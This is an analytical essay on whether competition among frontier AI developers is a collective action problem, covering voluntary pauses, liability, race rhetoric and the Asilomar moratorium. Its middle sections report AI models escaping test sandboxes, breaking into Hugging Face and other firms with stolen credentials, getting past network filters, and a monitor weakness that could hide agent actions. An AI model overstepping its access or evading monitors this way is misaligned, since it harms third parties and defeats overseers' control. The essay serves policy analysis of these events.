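The first three premises are enough to meet the definition Askell and colleagues use. The lack of an authority explains why the problem persists, since a body with power over every developer could require the care they all want. People make the same argument about countries, and a premise that is false for American companies may be true for the United States and China.

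### A shared interest in more care

Some people see no need for AI companies to slow down because they think others exaggerate the danger. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to earlier technologies such as electricity and are sceptical of warnings about uncontrollable superintelligence. Others accept that there is some danger but expect a delay to do more harm. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing down but contains a good example of the harm delay can do. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure just a few years later.

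Developers can share an interest in more care even if they think disaster is unlikely. Suppose that 10 million people would die because slowing AI by a year delayed cures, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. The delay would then save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than an eighth of a percentage point. Someone who thinks the chance is only 1% could still accept the delay.

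Whether a year's delay would lower the risk depends on what researchers could do with it. Amodei says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He now thinks that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. A developer that thinks safety research will achieve little with or without a delay has no reason to want one, even if it is very worried about the risk.

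Several of Amodei's rivals appear to agree with him. Alberto Romero reports in his newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge, that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all expressed support for the September proposal. This is some evidence of a shared interest, but supporting a proposal in public is easy until someone has to delay a product. People outside the industry can also have a financial interest in fast AI development. According to Axios, a record one-third of American wealth is in shares that depend on the AI narrative.

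Some critics argue that more care by developers would not be enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). If these critics are right, even a careful race would end in disaster, and developers' common interest would be to stop. The collective action problem would then be harder, because each developer would have to give up much more.

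### Whether safety already pays

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that AI developers do not need one another's agreement to be careful. In *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, Mathur (2026) reports his reasoning that people will not want to use AI agents that depart from their instructions, and that companies are liable if their systems cause harm. As an example, Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking other companies to wait. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also expects market pressure to hold companies accountable, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

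If they are right, a careful developer loses little or nothing, and there is no collective action problem to solve. The drug industry offers some support for this view. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, even though they also gain from reaching the market early. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers have made those companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

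They expect these incentives to be weaker for AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, any more than they can assess an aircraft's software. Waiting to see which products cause accidents is a poor method if one accident could be catastrophic. The developer may not know how safe its model is either, and an overconfident company will spend too little on safety even if it would have to pay for all the damage. Very rapid progress could also give a company such a large advantage that customers and courts would react too late to affect its decisions.

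Liability is also limited because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $10 billion. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk, even though removing it would be worth $100 billion to society. Insurance would help only if an insurer could cover a loss that large.

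Zuckerberg's argument is strongest for failures that customers notice and dislike. A business will soon abandon an agent that deletes its files. But customers who want help with a cyberattack will prefer a model that provides it, and their victims may not be customers at all. The market can also reward behavior that puts customers themselves at risk, as it did when people who tried OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o liked it.

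Events in 2026 give Zuckerberg some support. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training while reportedly preparing to go public at trillion-dollar valuations. Neither company can have expected the pause to ruin its prospects with investors. On 30 November, soon after its listing, Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next model from November to January. Its shares rose 5% that day, according to CNBC figures in the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, especially after a volatile first week, but investors did not panic.

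However, the summer pauses came after AI models had broken into other organisations' systems, so they are better evidence that companies respond to embarrassing failures than that the market rewards them for preventing failures nobody has seen. Before its listing, Anthropic repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. Zuckerberg has not said how much business Meta lost because of the Muse delay, so it is hard to tell whether the company sacrificed anything.

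Amodei's theory of a "race to the top" is a more careful version of the claim that safety is good for business. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of its value.

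This mechanism should work best for practices that are visible and fairly easy to copy, such as publishing a risk report. It is less likely to make a company give up six months of progress. Amodei accepts that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real" and says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its lead to follow its mission. If he is right, prioritizing safety can sometimes leave a company worse off commercially.

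### What a careful leader could achieve

A developer far enough ahead might not need its rivals to cooperate. In Armstrong's model, a larger lead lets the leader choose more safety and still win. Askell and colleagues expect a company with a large lead to have less reason to trade safety for speed, and cite research suggesting that endless technology races tend to produce one dominant leader. Romero thinks Anthropic and OpenAI already dominate progress at the frontier.

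How much one company can reduce the total risk by being careful depends on how that risk is divided among developers. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, which makes the total risk about 9.6%. If one of them becomes perfectly safe, the total falls only to 7.8%. If instead the most capable developer has a 6% chance and the other four have 1% each, the total is about 9.7%, and it falls to 3.9% when the leader becomes perfectly safe. So if most of the danger comes from the most advanced models, a careful leader can remove most of the risk by itself.

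The benefit lasts only until someone else builds an equally dangerous model. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's November essay, cites his remark that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, its six-week training delay would use up nearly half of it. At least one rival was not waiting, since Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

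A company that stopped entirely would soon lose any lead it had. Fudan University, describing a proposal for a conditional pause, gives the usual reasoning: a laboratory that stops alone falls behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims. Amodei similarly argues that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

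Both arguments work best for harms that spread widely, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can shut down. A company acting alone can secure much of the benefit of protecting its own users, and it can help everyone by publishing safety methods even if no other company does. The premise that one developer's care is not enough therefore holds for catastrophic risks but not for many ordinary ones.

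A very large lead would have drawbacks too. Askell and colleagues note that a company that could keep all competitors out would probably have less market incentive to make its product safe, because customers could not go elsewhere. And a company can only build such a lead by moving fast. Mowshowitz objects that by racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, Anthropic induces others to race too. He thinks the example does not justify this, because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. Amodei argues that the race to the top works better from the front of the field.

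### Who could bind the companies

Congress could require the leading American developers to test their models or delay their releases, and in 2026 the executive branch temporarily kept models from both Anthropic and OpenAI off the market. So the premise that nobody has authority over the developers is false within the United States. These companies lack binding rules mainly because officials and legislators have chosen not to make them.

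Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation has largely stalled, with Republicans following President Donald Trump in dismissing calls for regulation. That may change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, though the White House could resist. Officials could also do more with existing laws. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

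Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that national rules might just lead countries to compete for AI companies, since private developers can generally relocate. This is less convincing now that a leading model requires a site with 100,000 GPUs. A company can move its headquarters fairly quickly, but not a data centre and its power supply. It would also still want to sell to American customers, which gives the US government some influence over it wherever it is based.

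No authority binds both American and Chinese developers. A government that regulates its own companies may fear that the other country will benefit, just as a company fears that its rivals will. In comments on the July statement, Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the situation to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

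The collective action problem is harder to solve between countries than between companies in one country. Within the United States, a law could solve it if enough legislators wanted one. Legislators can cite foreign competition as a reason not to pass a strict law, but it hardly explains why they haven't passed modest ones. For example, requiring independent tests that the leading companies say they already support would slow American developers very little.

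### Talk of a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argue in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that the rhetoric of an AI race carries its own risks because it can help bring about the competition it describes.

The assurance game shows how this could happen. With the payoffs used earlier, a company should be careful if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that its rival will be careful too. Suppose its estimate starts at 60% but falls to 40% after it hears repeatedly that its rival will stop at nothing. It will then choose to be fast. Its rival sees this, becomes more pessimistic and speeds up as well. Both companies now have good evidence of a race, even though the talk of one was false when it began.

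Askell and colleagues recognise a similar danger in their own work. To study a bad case, they often assume that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this. They warn that the assumption "can be self-fulfilling". An engineer who hears that safety staff are only there for public relations may stop raising problems, and an executive may decide that nobody expects restraint from the company.

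This criticism matters less if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where trust alone would not make them careful. Refusing to mention competition could also do harm where the competition is real. The employees who signed the July statement, for example, would have struggled to explain why they needed help without mentioning it.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that countries racing for superintelligence would defeat their own aims. A country that races for security may provoke a war with a frightened rival or build a system it cannot control. If governments accepted this argument, they would prefer mutual restraint to winning the race. The prisoner's dilemma between them would then become an assurance game, in which each government would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same.

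The argument depends heavily on the odds of those disasters. A government that is confident it can control its AI and expects its rival to back down could accept the reasoning and still think racing is worthwhile. But the argument shifts the question from whether countries can act against their interests to whether they understand them. Intelligence about a rival's plans would help with the first question, and evidence about how hard superintelligence is to control would help with the second.

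### The people left out

The players in the usual games are companies or states, not the public. Karpf thinks this leaves out the main issue, which is who gets to decide how fast AI develops. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and that every part of the proposal would benefit Anthropic. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares in the company.

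In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, Merchant (2026) makes a similar criticism of a bill that Anthropic showed lawmakers in October. Citing Politico, he says the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The government could not block a model for putting a million people out of work, even if that effect were certain.

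There is strong reason to be suspicious of solutions that companies design. Companies that solve their collective action problem will settle on what suits them, as sellers do when they agree to end a price war, and they may take much less care than the public would choose. They may also prefer rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

It is a weaker reason to reject the diagnosis. Giving the public control over American AI companies would not remove the competition with China, and voters might want their country to win. Karpf and Amodei are also closer than they appeared in September, when Karpf accused Amodei of wanting the industry to regulate itself. In November, Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he asked for binding laws. They still disagree about how much influence the companies should have over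 those laws.

### Whether competition excuses the companies

A company that says it is trapped in a collective action problem is also offering an excuse. It seems unfair to blame a company if any competitor would have done the same. The excuse has some merit for a hockey player who doesn't wear a helmet, because he mainly endangers himself. It is much less convincing for a company that endangers people who never agreed to take part.

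Experts do not seem to accept the excuse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. In late 2025, 272 AI experts assessed 24 kinds of risk over the following five years. For nearly all of these risks, they gave developers of general-purpose AI a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 out of 5, where 5 means "primarily responsible". Governments, regulators and standards bodies received similar ratings. The experts considered AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable, but for most risks they rated the public's responsibility at only 2 or 3.

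Saeri and colleagues describe the situation as a collective action problem and still hold developers responsible. Competition may keep companies from acting on that responsibility, which is a reason for outsiders to enforce it.

The experts also gave "competitive dynamics" a severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list.

| Competitive dynamics, late 2025 to late 2030 | Experts' average estimate |
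|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophic harm if existing practices continue | 16.6% |
| Chance with pragmatic, cost-effective measures | 7% |

In this study, a catastrophe could be more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so these are not estimates of the chance of human extinction. The description the experts received defined competitive dynamics as a race that increases the risk of unsafe releases. Their answers therefore indicate how harmful they expect such a race to be, and are not independent evidence that competition makes companies less careful.

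The fall from 16.6% to 7% was among the largest in the study. This could mean that the experts think racing is easier to control than other dangers, or only that a high estimate has more room to fall. The study did not specify the measures, so one expert may have imagined a treaty and another a testing standard. All the experts also chose the three risks that worried them most, and competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. Some may have seen it as a cause of other dangers on the list, such as cyberattacks, and chosen those instead.

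A company's attitude to regulation is a reasonable test of whether it is trapped by competition. If a company wants to be more careful but would fall behind if it did so alone, it should welcome a rule that makes its rivals equally careful, even if the rule is inconvenient. A company that opposes every such rule might have good objections to each, but it can't also blame its rivals for its lack of care.

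## What happens when one company holds back

Frontier developers have held back several times with no rule or agreement to make their rivals do the same. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one for spam and fake news. It then released larger versions in stages, finishing in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates had published a copy of the full model, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

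Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly because it did not want to set off a commercial race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Both companies delayed their own models without delaying the technology by much. Leading models have since become much harder to copy (nobody could rebuild GPT-6 Astra for $50,000), so a leader that holds back today might give the world more time.

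### Promises to stop

Developers later tried to decide in advance when they would stop. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, sorts models into AI Safety Levels based on the rules for American biological laboratories. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, a level 2 model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but no more reliably or fully than a web search, while a level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge. If Anthropic could not put the level 3 protections in place immediately, it had to weaken the model or postpone its release. It also promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its safeguards.

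The policy faced a test in February 2025, when safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. Competitors were about to release models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He delayed the release anyway, which he called painful. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. The episode doesn't show what Amodei would have done if the tests had gone badly and the delay had lasted months.

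OpenAI revised its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, two months later. The earlier version had ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. OpenAI would now consider releasing even a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one, according to TechRider's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, citing Fortune. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm.

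Anthropic removed its promise to pause in February 2026. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Under the new policy, Anthropic would hold back for this reason only if it had a significant lead.

This is the collective action argument, used by a company to explain its own conduct. The argument is reasonable if the company's rivals are less careful, but every developer can believe that about the others. The change also makes Anthropic behave more like the leader in Armstrong's model, whose safety depends on the size of its lead. A firm promise to pause could have reassured rivals that they would not lose ground to Anthropic by being careful, but a promise that lapses when the race is close does not reassure them when they most need it.

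Anthropic nevertheless began its longest voluntary delay in the same month, holding back Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding security flaws. Amodei later wrote that the delay had lasted from February to June and that the company had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary. The delay is consistent with the new policy because Anthropic had the lead the policy required.

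In June, Anthropic argued that people should be able to slow or temporarily halt AI development if they need to. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued in a report that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Neither company offered to stop first. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, four days after its call for a coordinated slowdown, according to The Next Web.

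### The Hugging Face break-in

The incident that changed both companies' behaviour began with a test called ExploitGym, in which OpenAI's models had to turn software flaws into working attacks. Some models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in the company's servers. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

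OpenAI had monitored the internal work it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model could use tools. In September, Altman admitted that the safety policies AI companies had written years earlier, including OpenAI's, focused on the release of finished models and overlooked their development (posts translated in Infobae, *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine*, 2026). The promises to stop had therefore mostly covered release, which was the wrong stage.

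After the break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restarted them one at a time under tighter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, and the longer delay to its largest planned run. OpenAI also took these measures because it had concluded on 7 August that Astra might have "Critical" hacking ability, and its framework required stronger safeguards before development could continue at full speed. Smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

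The total cost is hard to estimate. Experts told Fortune that investigating the break-in had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing power, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive. The monitoring OpenAI introduced may cost more in the long run, because the company estimates that it takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A rival could save computing power by monitoring less, which outsiders would find much harder to notice than a missed release date.

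OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it announced the slowdown. In a test modelled on the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the older model. OpenAI credits several long-running projects for Astra's better behaviour, so the pause was at most part of the reason. Still, if these figures are even roughly right, the improvement was well worth a four-week delay.

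Anthropic first responded that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Within two weeks it disclosed that it had also paused some training. It had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that the pause affected unreleased models and lasted several weeks, so it may already have been under way when Anthropic implied it did not need one.

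Anthropic stopped using its riskier training environments and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. Product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Other developers had similar accidents. Meta reported in August that its Muse model had broken into another company during a test. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

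### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September, another OpenAI model exploited a gap in the network filters to consult an outside chatbot while trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog post. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours because an automatic shutdown failed. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that staff should pause any activity that triggered a top-priority alert if they could not rule out a real violation within 30 minutes.

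For 11 days, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally. It resumed work on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. In the meantime it had set teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. The agents escaped from their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to OpenAI's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws the agents found, and said that none gave agents an easy way onto the internet without the monitors noticing.

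Nobody outside the company has confirmed that the repairs were sufficient. In an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI expects that future models may find new ways out.

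During the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. This may have been a larger sacrifice than the pause, because an interrupted training run can resume where it stopped, while an unreleased model earns nothing and falls behind as rivals improve theirs.

OpenAI later said that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", but gave no figure. It also complained that it had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into the pause. It must have planned the release earlier, so it was not reacting to OpenAI's trouble, but it did not delay the release either.

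### A delay without an incident

The training delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November was different because no accident had prompted it. The company put off pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said the delay was meant to achieve a higher standard of safety and would last longer than six weeks if he was not satisfied with progress by January. In September he had warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents that could seize parts of the internet, as reported in *Altman e Musk endossam fala de CEO da Anthropic sobre riscos* (2026).

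Anthropic used the time to move engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security work. Dozens had moved by the end of November and more than 100 others were following. The company also began training sensitive models on isolated computers to make their weights harder to steal. But it continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

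The company also acted on its own in pausing the general release of new advanced models and saying it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research to make later models more capable, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Safety research is exempt from the waiting period. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety. This is a weakness because much of the work serves both safety and capability.

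Tech Trenches also points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can see when pretraining begins. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, though as a risk for investors, in the document it filed for its public offering in October. The company is unlikely to have invented the delay, because a false statement in that document could have legal consequences. The disclosure also means that the November essay announced a decision Anthropic had made before it listed its shares.

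The 5% rise in Anthropic's shares that CNBC reported was probably an early figure. The shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It is unclear how investors judged the delay, because the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close, which forced many funds to buy them.

Six weeks is also short compared with the time Anthropic had gained by speeding up. METR estimated in the autumn that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks did at the old speed.

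### How the record compares with the prediction

| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped, and for how long | Cost to the company | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | Fear of misuse | Publication of the full GPT-2, nine months | Probably little | Two graduates published a copy |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Fear of starting a race | Release of Claude, until March 2023 | The chance to be first | OpenAI released ChatGPT |
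| Anthropic, February 2025 | Possible help with biological weapons | Release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, almost a week | A slight delay | Prepared their own releases |
| Anthropic, February to June 2026 | Mythos's hacking ability | Release of Mythos, about four months | Much of its lead | Narrowed the gap |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Some reinforcement learning, two weeks; the largest run, until 28 August | A quarter of production engineering projects paused; more monitoring | Anthropic said its safeguards prevented such behaviour |
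| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Break-ins by Claude during tests | Some training of unreleased models, several weeks | About 150 product engineers moved; new features paused | OpenAI released Astra |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | A model reached an outside chatbot | Training and internal use of its most capable models, 11 days | A "real competitive cost", with no figure | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
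| OpenAI, September 2026 | Unauthorised behaviour | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, with no end date | Income from a new model | Google released Gemini 4 models |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | No incident | Pretraining of its next model, at least six weeks | Part of a lead of a few months | OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence, but no matching delay |

Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped valuable work without assurance that their rivals would do the same, so the prediction that no company will hold back alone is false. In a strict prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, neither would have stopped.

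A weaker prediction, that companies hold back only for as long as they can without losing their place, fits the evidence better. All the training pauses of 2026 were short compared with the few months that usually separate American developers. The longest voluntary release delay that year was for Mythos, whose developer was several months ahead. Altman described the aim as progress that is slower than it could be, and said slowing down does not mean stopping. GPT-6.1 Astra fits the prediction less well, since OpenAI shelved it with no end date when rivals were close.

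There is little evidence that one company's restraint slows the others. No rival delayed a release to match OpenAI's August or September pause, and Anthropic's summer pause followed its own accidents. The pauses made particular models safer, or at least gave staff time to try, but they probably had much less effect on how fast the field moved.

These are also only the cases that became public. Companies like to announce their restraint, but they have good reason not to disclose proposals to delay that were rejected internally. Nobody can therefore say how often developers hold back when they should.

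### Other reasons to stop

Self-interest explains the summer pauses quite well. A model that breaks into another company exposes its developer to lawsuits and lost customers, and a model that can escape a test can also damage the developer's own systems. OpenAI resumed work once it considered its own systems secure. Anthropic's November delay, which no accident prompted, was also partly meant to protect the company's weights from theft. If self-interest is the main explanation, companies will be much less willing to stop for dangers that fall mostly on other people.

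Fear of regulators is a less convincing explanation, because it hardly explains why OpenAI paused training that the public would never have seen. Executives did have reason to be cautious about releases, since officials had already kept models from both companies off the market and the government was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release. But a White House official said that OpenAI had told the government about Astra's delay voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

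Pressure from staff is harder to rule out. A company that depends on a few hundred scarce researchers has a commercial reason to listen to them. Many OpenAI employees had signed the July statement before the company announced its August pause, and researchers' objections contributed directly to the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, resigned too late to explain the summer pauses, but his resignation may have influenced later decisions.

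Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists three cynical explanations: the leading companies want to shut out competitors, they want to reduce spending before going public, or they have run out of computing power. The last does not fit OpenAI well, because it restarted its largest run within weeks while using more computing power for monitoring. Eight days before the September pause began, Altman also ruled out a public offering in 2026. A financial motive is more plausible for Anthropic, which announced its delay eleven days after its shares began trading. But it kept releasing products on schedule, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, so it was not obviously short of money or chips.

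A comfortable lead made it easier for Anthropic to delay, but a lead alone cannot make a company hold back, because the company can always use it to get further ahead. OpenAI paused even though its rivals were close behind.

### The race to the top

Amodei thinks a careful company can influence the rest of the industry as well as limit the danger from its own models. His theory of a "race to the top" relies on competition for staff, on rivals adopting the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and on detailed public risk reports that help outsiders supervise the whole industry. He stresses that the phrase does not mean building safe AI faster than others build unsafe AI.

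The best evidence that companies copy each other's safety measures is the spread of written safety policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within eight months. Imitation only partly explains this, because the British government was also asking developers to publish such policies. The clearest case of copying came in September 2026, when Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access) on the day Amodei announced it, though a promise is easy to copy. Zvi Mowshowitz says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has since given evaluators the full access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect.

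Companies can also copy weaker commitments. In 2025, OpenAI made its safeguards partly dependent on rivals' conduct, and in 2026 Anthropic did the same with its promise to pause. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's change caused Anthropic's, but most of the evidence for the race to the top doesn't show causation either. Amodei says that other companies become interested in a practice after job candidates cite it, but he runs Anthropic, which benefits from that account. To test his claim, researchers would need to record when each developer adopted each practice, and compare the practices that Anthropic used in recruiting with those it did not.

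Amodei admits that the strategy also has a drawback, because a company at the front speeds up the whole field. Anthropic's existence makes the world safer only if its good example outweighs this effect. Suppose that without Anthropic there would be four frontier developers, each with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk would be 7.8%. If Anthropic joins them and its example reduces everyone's chance to 1.5%, its own included, the total falls to 7.3%. But if the faster race leaves less time for safety research and everyone's chance is 1.7%, the total is 8.2%. The world would then have been safer without Anthropic, even though each company is more careful than it would have been.

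The true figures are unknown, so Amodei's claim that Anthropic's record validates the strategy is stronger than the evidence. He also says the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. If so, Anthropic might keep much of its influence from slightly behind the frontier while doing less to speed up its rivals. But it would lose some revenue and recruits, and have fewer chances to study the most dangerous models before anyone else has them.

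## How other dangerous technologies were restrained

Frontier AI developers that held back on their own have mostly done so for weeks or months. Scientists and governments have restrained some other dangerous technologies for decades, even where one party could have gained by going ahead. Useful comparisons are genetic engineering in the 1970s, ozone-destroying chemicals, biological weapons, and cloned or gene-edited babies, because they differ in how much money was at stake and how easy it was to cheat.

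### Gene splicing and Asilomar

In June 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack called the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg to object to an experiment. Berg's student Janet Mertz planned to take genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and grow them in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, quotes Pollack's description of such research as a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg postponed the experiment, but by the summer of 1973 other researchers had put antibiotic-resistance genes into *E. coli* and found that the genes functioned there.

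In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria types of resistance that their species did not already have, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria can pass on (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). The letter had no legal force and many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Scientists had little to gain from breaking it in secret, because publishing their results would have revealed the breach.

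About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the seven-month-old moratorium with safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. Experiments that looked more dangerous required more secure laboratories, and the strictest level included airlocks and showers on leaving. Many experiments also required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

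The NIH could enforce the guidelines because it paid for most of the research. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the work but passed none, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Other federal agencies made the few private laboratories comply, and Canada and several western European countries adopted the same guidelines. In January 1979 the NIH relaxed the rules for *E. coli* because no experiment had done any harm. Berg (2004) wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health.

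The people who saw no danger were therefore probably right. The moratorium is still good evidence that rivals will stop for some months over a danger nobody has demonstrated, at least when they lose little by stopping, but it is not evidence that restraint prevents disasters.

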